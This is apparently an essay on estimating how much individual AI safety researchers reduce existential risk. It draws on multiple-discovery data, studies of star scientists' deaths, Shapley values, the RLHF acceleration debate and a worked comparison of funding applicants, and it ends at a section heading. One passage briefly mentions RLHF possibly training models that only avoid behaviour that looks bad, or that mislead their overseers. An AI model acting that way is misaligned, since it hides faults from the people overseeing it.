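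We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often a discovery would have been lost. If the number of people who independently find an idea follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, unrelated events) with mean m, discoveries with three finders should be m/3 times as common as those with two. Merton's figures then give a mean of about 0.85, so a scientist who finds an idea has roughly a 43% chance (e^−0.85) of being the only one to find it in the period. But the model predicts only about 13 cases with more than three finders, and Merton counted 34. Some ideas evidently attract far more people than others, so the average combines discoveries that were almost inevitable with others that depended on one person.

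Merton thought the record understates how often scientists independently make the same discovery, because they often drop a project when they learn that someone has finished first. He also saw that great scientists can be exceptional even when others frequently duplicate their work. He found that 30 other scientists, between them, made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Each discovery could have been made without Kelvin, but replacing him would have required many people. This doesn't mean Kelvin was worth 30 scientists, since several of them were as eminent as he was and all of them did other work.

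Data on scooping, when one group publishes a result just before another, show that credit is a poor measure of how much a researcher sped up a discovery. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to determine the structure of proteins, where a public database records when each team deposited its results. The scooped papers received about 45% of each pair's combined citations, so the winning papers received more than half, even though they might have brought the results forward by only a few months.

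People who study individual famous discoveries often estimate that the discoverer sped them up by a year or two. In *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical scientist guesses that others would have found the double helix one or two years after Watson and Crick did, and says the same of the laboratory's own best-known findings. These are opinions that nobody can test.

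As with Ada's and Ben's methods, we can measure a discovery's value by how many years earlier people can use it. That depends mainly on how many other people might find the result. Suppose each researcher in an area has a 1% chance per year of finding a particular idea. Without its discoverer, the idea would come about ten months later in an area with 122 other people, about the size of interpretability, and eight years later in an area with 12, about the size of theory.

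This changes when there is a deadline, as in the race to solve alignment before AGI. Finding a safety method earlier then helps only if AI systems would have become dangerous between the new date and the old one. If other work has to build on the method first, finding it earlier also helps by giving that work more time before the deadline. Years gained after the deadline don't help in either case.

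Nobody knows the date, so suppose there is a constant chance h per year that the deadline arrives, and that other people would find the method at a rate of r per year. For a researcher who has just found it, the probability that the deadline would have come before anybody else found it is

h / (h + r)

With h at 10%, this probability is about 8% in the area with 122 other people and 45% in the area with 12. The idea in the small area would have been delayed ten times as long, but it is worth only six times as much. With h at 50%, the probabilities are 29% and 81%, and the ratio falls below 3. A close deadline therefore makes ordinary accelerations more valuable and reduces the advantage of ideas that nobody else would have had for decades. The average number of years gained before the deadline is 1/(h + r), so it has the same ratio.

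### Why similar researchers find the same ideas

The number of other people in an area matters only if they could find the same things. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, set out in full the model of diminishing returns that Epoch AI describes. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. Their subject is the contribution of AI agents, which can pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while humans can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left after some work by both is

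λ exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) exp(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, where only human effort appears.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms as much as a professional would in a week to a month. But running an agent twice wouldn't match two weeks or two months of professional work.

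Their model doesn't compare human researchers with each other, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose 100 ideas would be useful for some safety problem. Any competent researcher could find 80 of them, but only someone with an unusual background could find the other 20. A newcomer has time to find 39% of the ideas within their reach that nobody has found yet. Earlier researchers have already found 86% of the 80 common ideas if the area is crowded, and 18% if it is neglected.

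| New ideas found by | Crowded area | Neglected area |
|---|---|---|
| A common kind of researcher | 4.3 | 26 |
| A common kind of researcher, twice as fast | 6.8 | 41 |
| An unusual researcher of ordinary speed | 12.1 | 34 |
| A common kind of researcher, infinitely fast | 10.8 | 66 |

In the crowded area, a researcher with unusual ideas and ordinary speed adds more than one with common ideas, however fast, because only 10.8 common ideas are left. Being twice as fast is worth more than having unusual ideas in the neglected area. Two people with the same measured output can therefore have very different counterfactual impact. In crowded areas, a funder who ranks candidates by output will undervalue those with unusual ideas.

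The model also shows why contributions don't add up. The earlier researchers in the crowded area would find 69 ideas without the unusual newcomer, who would find 39 if nobody else worked there. Together they find 81 rather than 108. Cunningham and Shetty note the same overlap between humans and agents: counterfactual values calculated in this way sum to more than the total. (Dividing up the overlap needs a separate rule, such as the Shapley value.)

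A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible illustrates the difference between common and unusual ideas. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the deepest contributions was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, which came from original research and cut the time by 21%. Developers have since used it in much larger models. Another entrant achieved a larger cut, 32%, by combining techniques already known from other projects. But many contestants could have combined known techniques, whereas the field might have waited a long time for Muon. Muon could well rank higher if we count only the progress that would otherwise have come later.

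The apple tree model leaves out several things. Researchers can see which problems others are working on and avoid them, so they overlap less than people who search independently. Progress may depend on computing power for experiments as much as on ideas. Discoveries also open up new problems, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human breakthrough can put more ideas within the agents' reach. If a top researcher's work makes further discoveries easier for everyone, the model underestimates that researcher's contribution.

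An idea that only one person would have can be unusual because it is bad, and judges like those in the TASTE study may not be able to tell that it is bad.

### When star scientists disappear

The best evidence of what a field loses when a top researcher is gone comes from sudden deaths and dismissals. Voluntary departures are less informative, because people often leave when their work or their field is already in decline.

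In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these stars' collaborators with similar collaborators of stars who lived, covering 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator. After a star died, the collaborators' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover.

Each star had about 47 collaborators in the data, so these small individual losses added up to as much output as if two to four collaborators had stopped publishing. A count of a star's own publications doesn't include this loss.

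The 2008 working paper of *Superstar Extinction* tests several explanations. Grief doesn't fit, since the effect took three or four years to become clear and seemed permanent. The effect was no different for collaborators who had worked at the star's institution, or when the star had links to the committees that award federal grants. Collaborators whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, 12.2%, and the loss was greater when the star's work was highly cited. This suggests that collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026) also studied unexpected deaths in the life sciences, and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among partners who were intellectually close to the star.

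After a star researcher dies, their collaborators still seem able to find new partners. According to *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, these collaborators' networks developed in the same way as those of collaborators whose star was still active. But the new partners apparently didn't bring the same ideas as the star.

People who aren't stars also make their colleagues more productive. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died prematurely, most of whom were ordinary inventors. Eight years after the deaths, their co-inventors were earning 4% less than comparable inventors and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, which suggests that colleagues become more productive as they gain experience working together. The 15% drop is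 larger than the effect of a star scientist's death on collaborators' papers, though patents and papers aren't directly comparable. It would be a mistake to credit a top researcher for helping colleagues but not a median one.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger shock in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities, most of them because they were Jewish, and some departments lost many people while others lost none. Waldinger compared these losses with the destruction of university buildings by Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

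The dismissal of stars did much more damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A top researcher can therefore raise an organisation's output without collaborating with anybody. This effect also creates the largest difference between a department's loss and the loss to science. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, and a good researcher whom the star would have attracted to Göttingen presumably went somewhere else. Similarly, an AI safety organisation that hires a star may gain a whole team that would otherwise have worked at another safety organisation.

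*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) tests whether the dismissals harmed the colleagues who remained, using data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. In the published version, losing even excellent colleagues in the same department had no measurable effect on the output of established scientists. This fits the American finding that being in the same institution as the star didn't matter. Clarivate, a company that analyses research data, contrasts this result with Waldinger's earlier paper on mathematics students, for whom the quality of their professors did matter. Much of a star's value to others may therefore lie in supervision, which AI safety organisations say they lack.

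### Outsiders who enter after a death

Stars also affect people they don't collaborate with. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at everyone in each star's subfields. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content, rather than by who cites whom, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 stars had been working shortly before they died. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who survived.

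| Papers by | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors except the star | +5.2% |

The last figure is imprecise and could be zero, but non-collaborators clearly published more, especially highly cited papers. Their output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and who could make different discoveries from the researchers already there. They addressed the subfield's central questions, but cited recent work from other areas and often didn't cite the star at all.

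Azoulay and colleagues (2019) think outsiders had stayed away because they preferred not to compete with a dominant figure. The citation data fit this explanation, as the rise was about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star and about 4% after the death of a less cited one. The stars hadn't kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant committee in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders also entered less where the star's collaborators sat on grant committees, wrote editorials or received much of the subfield's funding, though those comparisons are less certain.

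A star can therefore both help collaborators and discourage rivals. For example, a star might publish 8 papers a year in a subfield where everyone else publishes 100, with collaborators writing 11 of those 100, as in the data. After the star's death, the subfield would lose the star's 8 papers a year and about 2 from collaborators, but gain nearly 8 from non-collaborators. The net loss would be under 3 papers a year, about a third of the star's output.

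The star may be less replaceable than this suggests. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that the total output of these non-collaborators didn't rise, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Science as a whole loses fewer than 3 papers if those other papers would have been worthless, but if they would have been equally valuable, it loses the star's 8 papers and possibly some of the collaborators' work too. In AI safety, the loss depends on what the newcomers would otherwise be doing, since someone who moves to alignment from advertising algorithms adds far more than someone who moves from interpretability.

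### From biomedicine to a small, young field

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences. AI safety is a much smaller field than American medicine, with perhaps 600 to 1,200 technical researchers, while American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. The subfields in the study were small, though, with an average of 76 papers by the time of the star's death, so a single line of research in AI safety might be of similar size. But AI safety may lack a large supply of outsiders who are ready to enter. Many people in machine learning have the right skills, but most would first have to take an interest in catastrophic risk, and many could earn more where they are.

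Close connections within a field might also slow entry. In the medical data, non-collaborators' output rose by about 14% in subfields where co-authors formed looser networks and by 7% in tightly knit ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A field of a thousand people with a handful of funders is probably tightly knit. If outsiders are slow to replace a top AI safety researcher, that person's counterfactual impact looks large, but this may be partly because the field's close connections make it hard to enter.

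Strong leaders may do more good in a field's early years. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) suggest that gatekeeping can help a new field make cumulative progress using shared assumptions and methods. But gatekeeping could equally commit the field to a mistaken approach before anyone has tested the alternatives, and the medical data can't show which happens. The data are also weak evidence about industrial research or about fields that rely on scarce equipment, where insiders are more likely to take over. Safety teams inside large AI companies fit both descriptions.

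The studies also define a star fairly broadly. Azoulay and his colleagues drew the deceased scientists from elite groups that made up about 5% of their profession. In a field of 600, that is 30 people rather than the 6 above the 99th percentile. The effects on collaborators and outsiders were both larger for more highly cited stars, so the averages probably understate the effects at the very top.

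When a scientist dies at 57, their methods, students and reputation remain, so the experiments measure what the next few years of an established person's work would have added. A funder needs to know this when renewing a grant. The experiments don't show what would have happened if the person had never entered the field, an effect that could be much larger for the founders of a young field.

Timing may matter most. Growth among outsiders took about five years to make up fully for the decline among the star's collaborators. If dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has about a 40% chance of arriving before the field recovers.

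## Dividing a reduction in risk among many contributors

Studies of deaths and dismissals show roughly what a field loses when one scientist is gone. That loss can't be treated as the scientist's share of the field's achievements, because most results need several people at once, and the losses from removing each person separately add up to more than the result.

Suppose a theorist designs a safeguard, an engineer builds it, and together they remove 100 microdooms. The safeguard needed both of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 microdooms, and the total is 200, twice the actual reduction. Now suppose two engineers each build a working version of the same safeguard. If either hadn't built one, the company would have used the other's, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at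 roughly the same time. By this measure, neither of them made a difference, apart from any time saved.

These figures aren't mistakes, because counterfactual impacts don't have to sum to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the winner. The winner and those two judges could each have changed the result alone, so three people are each fully responsible for it. If 600 researchers each correctly reported their own counterfactual impact, the sum could be several times the risk the field removed, or close to zero.

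### Parfit's trapped miners

An obvious fix is to split the total, so that five people who jointly save a hundred lives get credit for 20 each. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view and argued that people who follow it will do less good than they could.

In his first case, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Five people could go, but one of them could instead save ten other people single-handedly elsewhere. If that person joins the rescue, an equal share of the lives saved is 20, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining saves no one extra and the ten other people die.

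In the second case, only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That person's share of the miners is 25, which is fewer than 50, but if they leave to save the 50, all 100 miners die.

Parfit tried to fix the view by adjusting each person's share for the effect of their joining on everyone else's. In the first case, the fifth person's arrival lowers each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, and subtracting that total loss of 20 from the fifth person's own share of 20 leaves 0. In the second case, joining raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25, and adding that total gain of 75 to the joiner's own share of 25 makes 100. Both answers are now right, but the adjusted shares are now counterfactual impacts, so each rescuer in the second case counts as saving all hundred miners.

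Parfit didn't think the effects of single acts settled everything, though. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither shot makes a difference to whether the victim dies. Parfit thought each of them still acts wrongly, because together they kill someone. In the same way, an act that benefits nobody by itself can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses an objection by Eggleston, who thought this step commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which doesn't fit with his reasons for rejecting shares of the total.

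### One theorist and two engineers

The Shapley value, from a branch of mathematics called cooperative game theory, is a more careful way to split a total. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time. Credit each person with whatever the project gains when they join, then average over every possible order. For n contributors, person i receives

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

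where v(S) is what a group S would achieve without anybody else. The sum covers every group that doesn't include i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group has joined before i.

Suppose a result needs one theorist and at least one of two engineers, A and B. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the result |
|---|---|
| Theorist, A, B | A |
| Theorist, B, A | B |
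| A, theorist, B | Theorist |
| B, theorist, A | Theorist |
| A, B, theorist | Theorist |
| B, A, theorist | Theorist |

The three people can join the project in six possible orders. The theorist completes the result in four of them and each engineer in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for the theorist and 1/6 for each engineer. The theorist's counterfactual impact is 1 and each engineer's is 0, because the project would succeed without one of the engineers but not without the theorist. The theorist is therefore worth four times as much as an engineer by Shapley value, while the ratio of their counterfactual impacts has no finite value.

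The infinite ratio depends on the other engineer being certain to finish the job. If each engineer has a 90% chance of succeeding, the project succeeds 99% of the time with both and 90% with one. Removing an engineer then lowers the chance of success by 9 percentage points and removing the theorist lowers it by 99, a ratio of 11. The Shapley ratio falls only from 4 to 3.5.

Neither ratio measures how good the theorist is. With n interchangeable engineers who always succeed, the theorist's Shapley value is n/(n + 1) and each engineer's is 1/(n(n + 1)), so the ratio of the theorist's value to an engineer's is n². With ten engineers it would be 100, even if the theorist were mediocre but the only one available.

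Sempere's hiring example has the same structure. One organisation has a post that produces 100 units, and seven qualified applicants have nothing else to do. He gives the organisation 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but those figures are correct for six applicants. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8.

The answer also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If the two engineers count as one team, the team and the theorist get half each. If a funder without whom the project couldn't happen is added, the theorist's value falls to 5/12 and each engineer's to 1/12, which raises the ratio between them to 5. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts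 as ten agencies. An AI company could likewise count as one contributor or as thousands.

### Hiring, credit and several funders

Sempere recommends the Shapley value because it has several properties that no other rule combines. The values add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal credit, someone who never adds anything gets none, and nobody can gain credit by waiting to join last.

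He also argues that using Shapley values leads to better decisions. Suppose two funders have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both support the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 in total. Each funder's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so funders comparing Shapley values would choose the better plan.

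Counterfactual reasoning leads the funders to the worse plan, the joint project, only if each expects the other to support it. If each expects the other to choose a separate project, contributing to the joint one would achieve nothing, so both choose separate projects.

The Shapley value can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the first funder has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. The second can complete it and produce 15 units, or choose a separate project and produce 10. The second funder's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so a funder who compares Shapley values will choose the separate project and waste the first funder's money. This is the same mistake as leaving the platform in Parfit's second case. His first case has a counterpart too. Suppose a funder can support a project worth 3 that another funder will certainly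 pay for, or a project worth 1 that nobody else would support. Half the credit for the first project is 1.5, so it looks better than the second, even though it would go ahead without the funder's money and the second would not.

A defender of the Shapley value can answer that it should cover only people who haven't yet decided, with everyone else's choices treated as fixed. That gives the right answer in these cases. But when only one person still has to decide, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, so even on this version a funder who decides last should use counterfactual impact.

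Such a funder may be less common than it seems. Philanthropic funders make grants every year and watch each other. If one withdraws whenever another will pay, the others will learn to wait, and good projects might go unfunded for months. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation. That seems too strong even here, because funders who can talk to each other can compare what each joint plan would produce. They need a rule such as the Shapley value only to split the cost.

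| Question | What to use | Answer for the theorist and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should a project hire next? | Counterfactual impact, given the present staff | The theorist, if it has only engineers; one engineer, if it has only the theorist |
| How should contributors share a prize? | Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| What should several funders support together? | The total from each joint plan | The theorist and one engineer, with the other engineer's salary spent elsewhere |

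Dividing prizes by counterfactual impact would give everything to the theorist, which would discourage people from becoming engineers. But a funder choosing between a top researcher and several median ones faces the first question in the table and should use counterfactual impact.

### Why risk is harder to divide than citations

Both measures require estimating what would have happened without particular people. Citation estimates can draw on comparisons among thousands of papers, but an existential catastrophe happens at most once, so there are no repeated outcomes to compare.

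Suppose the whole field lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. An observer would have to watch about 13,500 histories with the field and as many without it to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards. Detecting the effect of one researcher who removes 100 microdooms would take about 140 million of each. The Shapley value also requires v(S) for every possible group, and 600 researchers can form about 4 × 10^180 groups. Sempere notes that analysts can get around the computing problem by sampling, but they would still have to guess what 300 particular researchers would have achieved without the other 300.

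Safeguards also overlap. Suppose the risk is 10% without safeguards, and two independent safeguards each prevent nine in ten catastrophes. Either one alone lowers the risk to 1%, and both together lower it to 0.1%. Together they reduce the risk by 9.9 percentage points, but removing either one raises it by only 0.9. Their counterfactual impacts therefore sum to 1.8 points, less than a fifth of the total reduction.

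Research lowers risk only if somebody uses it, and the people who decide whether to use it work mostly in AI companies and governments. A top researcher's method might remove 1,000 microdooms if the leading companies adopted it, but have only a 5% chance of adoption. A median researcher inside one of those companies might have a method worth 200 microdooms with a 50% chance. The expected reduction is then 50 microdooms for the top researcher and 100 for the median one. A civil servant who raised the first method's chance of adoption from 5% to 15% would add 100 microdooms to its expected reduction, twice the 50 expected without the civil servant's help.

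Progress may also be worthless until it reaches a threshold, as with the miners' lift, which three people can't raise. Suppose that solving a problem takes 100 units of progress, and a top researcher would contribute 10 units and a median researcher 1.

| Progress by everyone else | Top researcher | Median researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 80 units | makes no difference | makes no difference |
| 95 units | solves the problem | makes no difference |
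| 99.5 units | solves the problem | solves the problem |
| Anything from 50 to 150, equally likely | 10% chance of being decisive | 1% chance of being decisive |

If the threshold is known, the multiple can be 1, unbounded or undefined. If nobody knows how close the field is to the threshold, the multiple is again 10, the ratio of the two researchers' outputs. AI safety is surely closer to this case, in the last row, than to the others, so a threshold is a weaker reason to distrust the output ratio than it first appears.

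A researcher's influence also shows up in other people's work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes how it developed at OpenAI. He published his first post on the topic in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback immediately, rather than simulate it first. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano later took over that team, and Jan Leike took charge when Christiano left in 2021. Ryan Lowe led the work to put the results into products.

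Trying to isolate the value of Christiano's work in 2018, for example, would be hopeless, because that work depended on what he had done since 2015 and reached the public through people who continued the project after him.

Credit can also be divided among the years of one person's work. If a project takes five years and produces nothing until the end, losing any year loses the whole result, so each year has a counterfactual impact of 100% and a Shapley value of 20%. A funder asked to pay for only the last year gets the whole result for one year's salary, while one who funds the project from the start should expect to pay for all five. Renewing a promising grant can therefore be excellent value even if the project was a mediocre investment at the beginning.

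### When safety research does harm

So far every contribution has been positive or zero, but safety research can also increase risk. It might speed up AI capabilities, which leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. It might also create false confidence.

For example, suppose a company's precautions catch 60% of dangerous models, so 40% get through. An evaluator then invents a test that catches half of all dangerous models, regardless of whether the precautions would catch them. If the company keeps its old precautions, only 20% get through. But if it trusts the new test and relaxes its precautions until they catch only 10%, then 45% get through, which is more than before the test was invented, even though the test still catches half.

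The best-documented dispute about both kinds of harm is over RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew a great deal of money into AI. Two months later, Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF. He argued that researchers need basic alignment methods before they can work productively on harder problems, and that using RLHF on real systems would reveal where it fails. He thought this work had done little to speed up AI, because other techniques worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable.

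He also considered the objection that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid only behaviour that looks bad. He replied that people would otherwise have used cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

Christiano offered what he called a wild guess at the cost. His work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (A few tenths of a percent of four years is indeed a few days.)

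Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano objected that if Habryka also counted the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and every other cause in this way, their effects would add up to far more than the total to be explained.

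Another commenter replied that this isn't always an error, since if two founders each needed the other, each has the full effect. Christiano himself then gave a statistical version of the reply. If annual investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because their variances add up (100 × 10² = 100²), even though the individual effects would sum to $1 trillion.

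The two moved closer to agreement. Habryka explained that he was counting total investment in AI of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra investment would bring it forward by closer to eight to sixteen weeks.

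Later evidence didn't settle how much RLHF mattered. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked RLHF, behaved so erratically that Habryka called it commercially unviable. One reader countered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. *What just happened?* (Richard Ngo, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small RLHF model's answers to those of a model more than 100 times as large. Ngo believes the larger model had learned from examples of good answers instead. The finding is evidence that RLHF makes models more useful, but it doesn't show how long companies would have taken to develop RLHF without Christiano.

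A different critic argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but his reply applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived two years later, his work gave both safety researchers and companies two extra years with it. The disagreement is about which group made better use of that time.

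Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes the more troubling point that the main candidates to do the work instead were other researchers who said they were motivated by safety, and who also justified their work by saying that somebody else would have done it. As in the case of the two gunmen, each group can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed little, but if all of them had held back, they might have delayed the technology.

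The Shapley value divides responsibility among contributors better than counterfactual impact does. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first copy released does all 10 million units of damage. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero and a Shapley value of −1 million. But one of the ten can't use a Shapley value to decide whether to hold back if the other nine won't. It is most useful when the ten could still reach an agreement.

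Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that the field's incentives encouraged people to choose whichever counterfactual made their work look good. That seems a fair reason to be wary of any estimate in which researchers judge their own replaceability, including Christiano's estimate of a few days.

In the model of a race between AGI and an alignment solution, one career brought the solution forward by six days. If the same career also brought AGI forward by six days, it would achieve nothing. Christiano may well have sped up alignment by much more than six days, since the field was tiny in 2017, but nobody has measured how much he sped up either alignment or AGI.

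### Shares of a total that includes harm

A share of the total means little once some contributions are negative. Suppose three researchers work independently. The first removes 60 microdooms, the second removes 50, and the third adds either 100 or 120.

| | Third researcher adds 100 | Share of total | Third researcher adds 120 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 60 | 600% | 60 | −600% |
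| Second researcher | 50 | 500% | 50 | −500% |
| Third researcher | −100 | −1,000% | −120 | 1,200% |
| Total removed | 10 | 100% | −10 | 100% |

The first researcher does the same work in both cases, but their share changes from 600% to −600%. In the second case, the person who did all the harm has the largest positive share. The Shapley value doesn't help, because when people work independently it equals what each person adds. It is better to report the benefits and harms separately, in microdooms, and leave out the percentages.

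The same problem affects claims that the top 10% of researchers account for some fraction of a field's impact. If the field's benefits and harms nearly cancel, the top 10% could account for 500% of the net total without being unusually good.

Top researchers are also likely to have the largest effects in both directions. More people adopt their methods, and companies are more likely to build products on them. Suppose a top researcher's effect is ten times the size of a median researcher's, and that harm and benefit are equally large when they occur. If a researcher has a probability q of helping and an effect of size m, the expected contribution is

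m(2q − 1)

When both researchers have a 90% chance of helping, the top researcher is still worth ten times as much as the median one (8 compared with 0.8). If the top researcher's chance is only 60%, and the median researcher's is still 90%, the top researcher's expected contribution falls to 2, which is 2.5 times the median researcher's. At 54% their expected contributions are equal, and below 50% funding nobody would be better than funding the top researcher.

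It isn't clear whether top researchers are more or less likely to do harm. Good judgement about which questions matter should help them avoid it, but the most influential work tends to make AI systems more useful, as RLHF did. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* warns that building automated alignment researchers could repeat the mistake made with RLHF, because the work is so similar to improving AI in general.

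Even if each researcher in a field of 600 independently has only a 10% chance of doing more harm than good, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six people in the top 1% does. A funder considering one of those six should spend at least as much effort assessing whether their work does more good than harm as assessing its quality.

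## A worked comparison of a top and a median researcher

Suppose a funder has two applicants who want to do similar AI safety research for the same number of years. One has a record at the 99th percentile of the field and the other has a typical record. The funder wants to know how many times as much the first would achieve, and how much each would reduce risk.

### From a record to microdooms

The calculation starts with the ratio of the top researcher's output to the median researcher's. The AI Futures Project's estimate of research taste gives a ratio of 2.7. The figures in Daniel and Todd give 7.5 for physicists' career citations and 16 for citations to *Nature* papers. Daniel and Todd warn that comparing figures from different populations can mislead, so the three ratios give separate versions of the estimate rather than measurements of one quantity.

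The middle version seems best for AI safety. Taste doesn't include how much work a person gets done, and combining it with the spread in physicists' paper counts would raise 2.7 to about 5.2. The *Nature* figure comes from a Pareto curve fitted to an elite group. This comparison treats it as log-normal, which discounts an impressive record more than a Pareto curve would.

Next, the funder has to adjust these ratios, because they have seen only the researchers' records and not their actual output. If records correlate with the logarithm of output at ρ = 0.5, the shrinkage formula replaces each ratio with its square root, which gives 1.6, 2.7 and 4.0.

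The third step accounts for replacement. If the field is short of supervisors rather than money, each person the funder supports pushes somebody else out. After a chain of moves, someone who would have produced half as much as the typical applicant leaves the field. Subtracting this 0.5 from each applicant's output raises the middle ratio from 2.7 to 4.5.

The last step converts output into risk reduction. We assume the field has 1,000 technical researchers, roughly the middle of the range for late 2025 plus a year's growth. If a field of 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk, the logarithmic model implies that one more average researcher would remove about 17 microdooms. We also assume both applicants would work for ten years.

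An applicant with a typical record should expect to achieve slightly less than the average researcher. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that people who know nothing about where they will rank should expect to make the average contribution, which is higher than the median one. But a typical record is some evidence that an applicant is not exceptional, because an exceptional researcher would probably have a better one. In the middle version, this lowers the applicant's expected output to 0.91 times the average.

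| | Basis | Research taste | Career citations | *Nature* citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile ÷ median | forecasters' judgement; citation data | 2.7 | 7.5 | 16 |
| Top applicant's expected output (typical applicant = 1) | assumes ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Top applicant's output after displacement | assumes a loss of 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Typical applicant's output after displacement | the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
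| Ratio after displacement | | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Typical applicant's expected output ÷ average researcher's | assumes a log-normal distribution | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Top applicant, microdooms per career | assumes 17 per average researcher | 19 | 35 | 51 |
| Typical applicant, microdooms per career | the same | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Top applicant, microdooms per year | assumes a ten-year career | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
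| Typical applicant, microdooms per year | the same | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

If both applicants cost the same, the funder should support the top one in all three versions. In the middle version, this removes 2.8 more microdooms a year than supporting the median one. Displacement doesn't affect that difference, because the same person leaves the field either way.

Displacement does matter if the top applicant costs as much as four typical ones. With displacement, the ratio is 4.5, and the top applicant is a slightly better choice than the four. If money were the only constraint, the four grants would displace nobody, the ratio would be 2.7, and the funder should choose the four. The two options are equally good when the displaced person would have produced 42% as much as the typical applicant.

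### How far each input could move the answer

This table changes one input of the middle version at a time. Each range is an assumption meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

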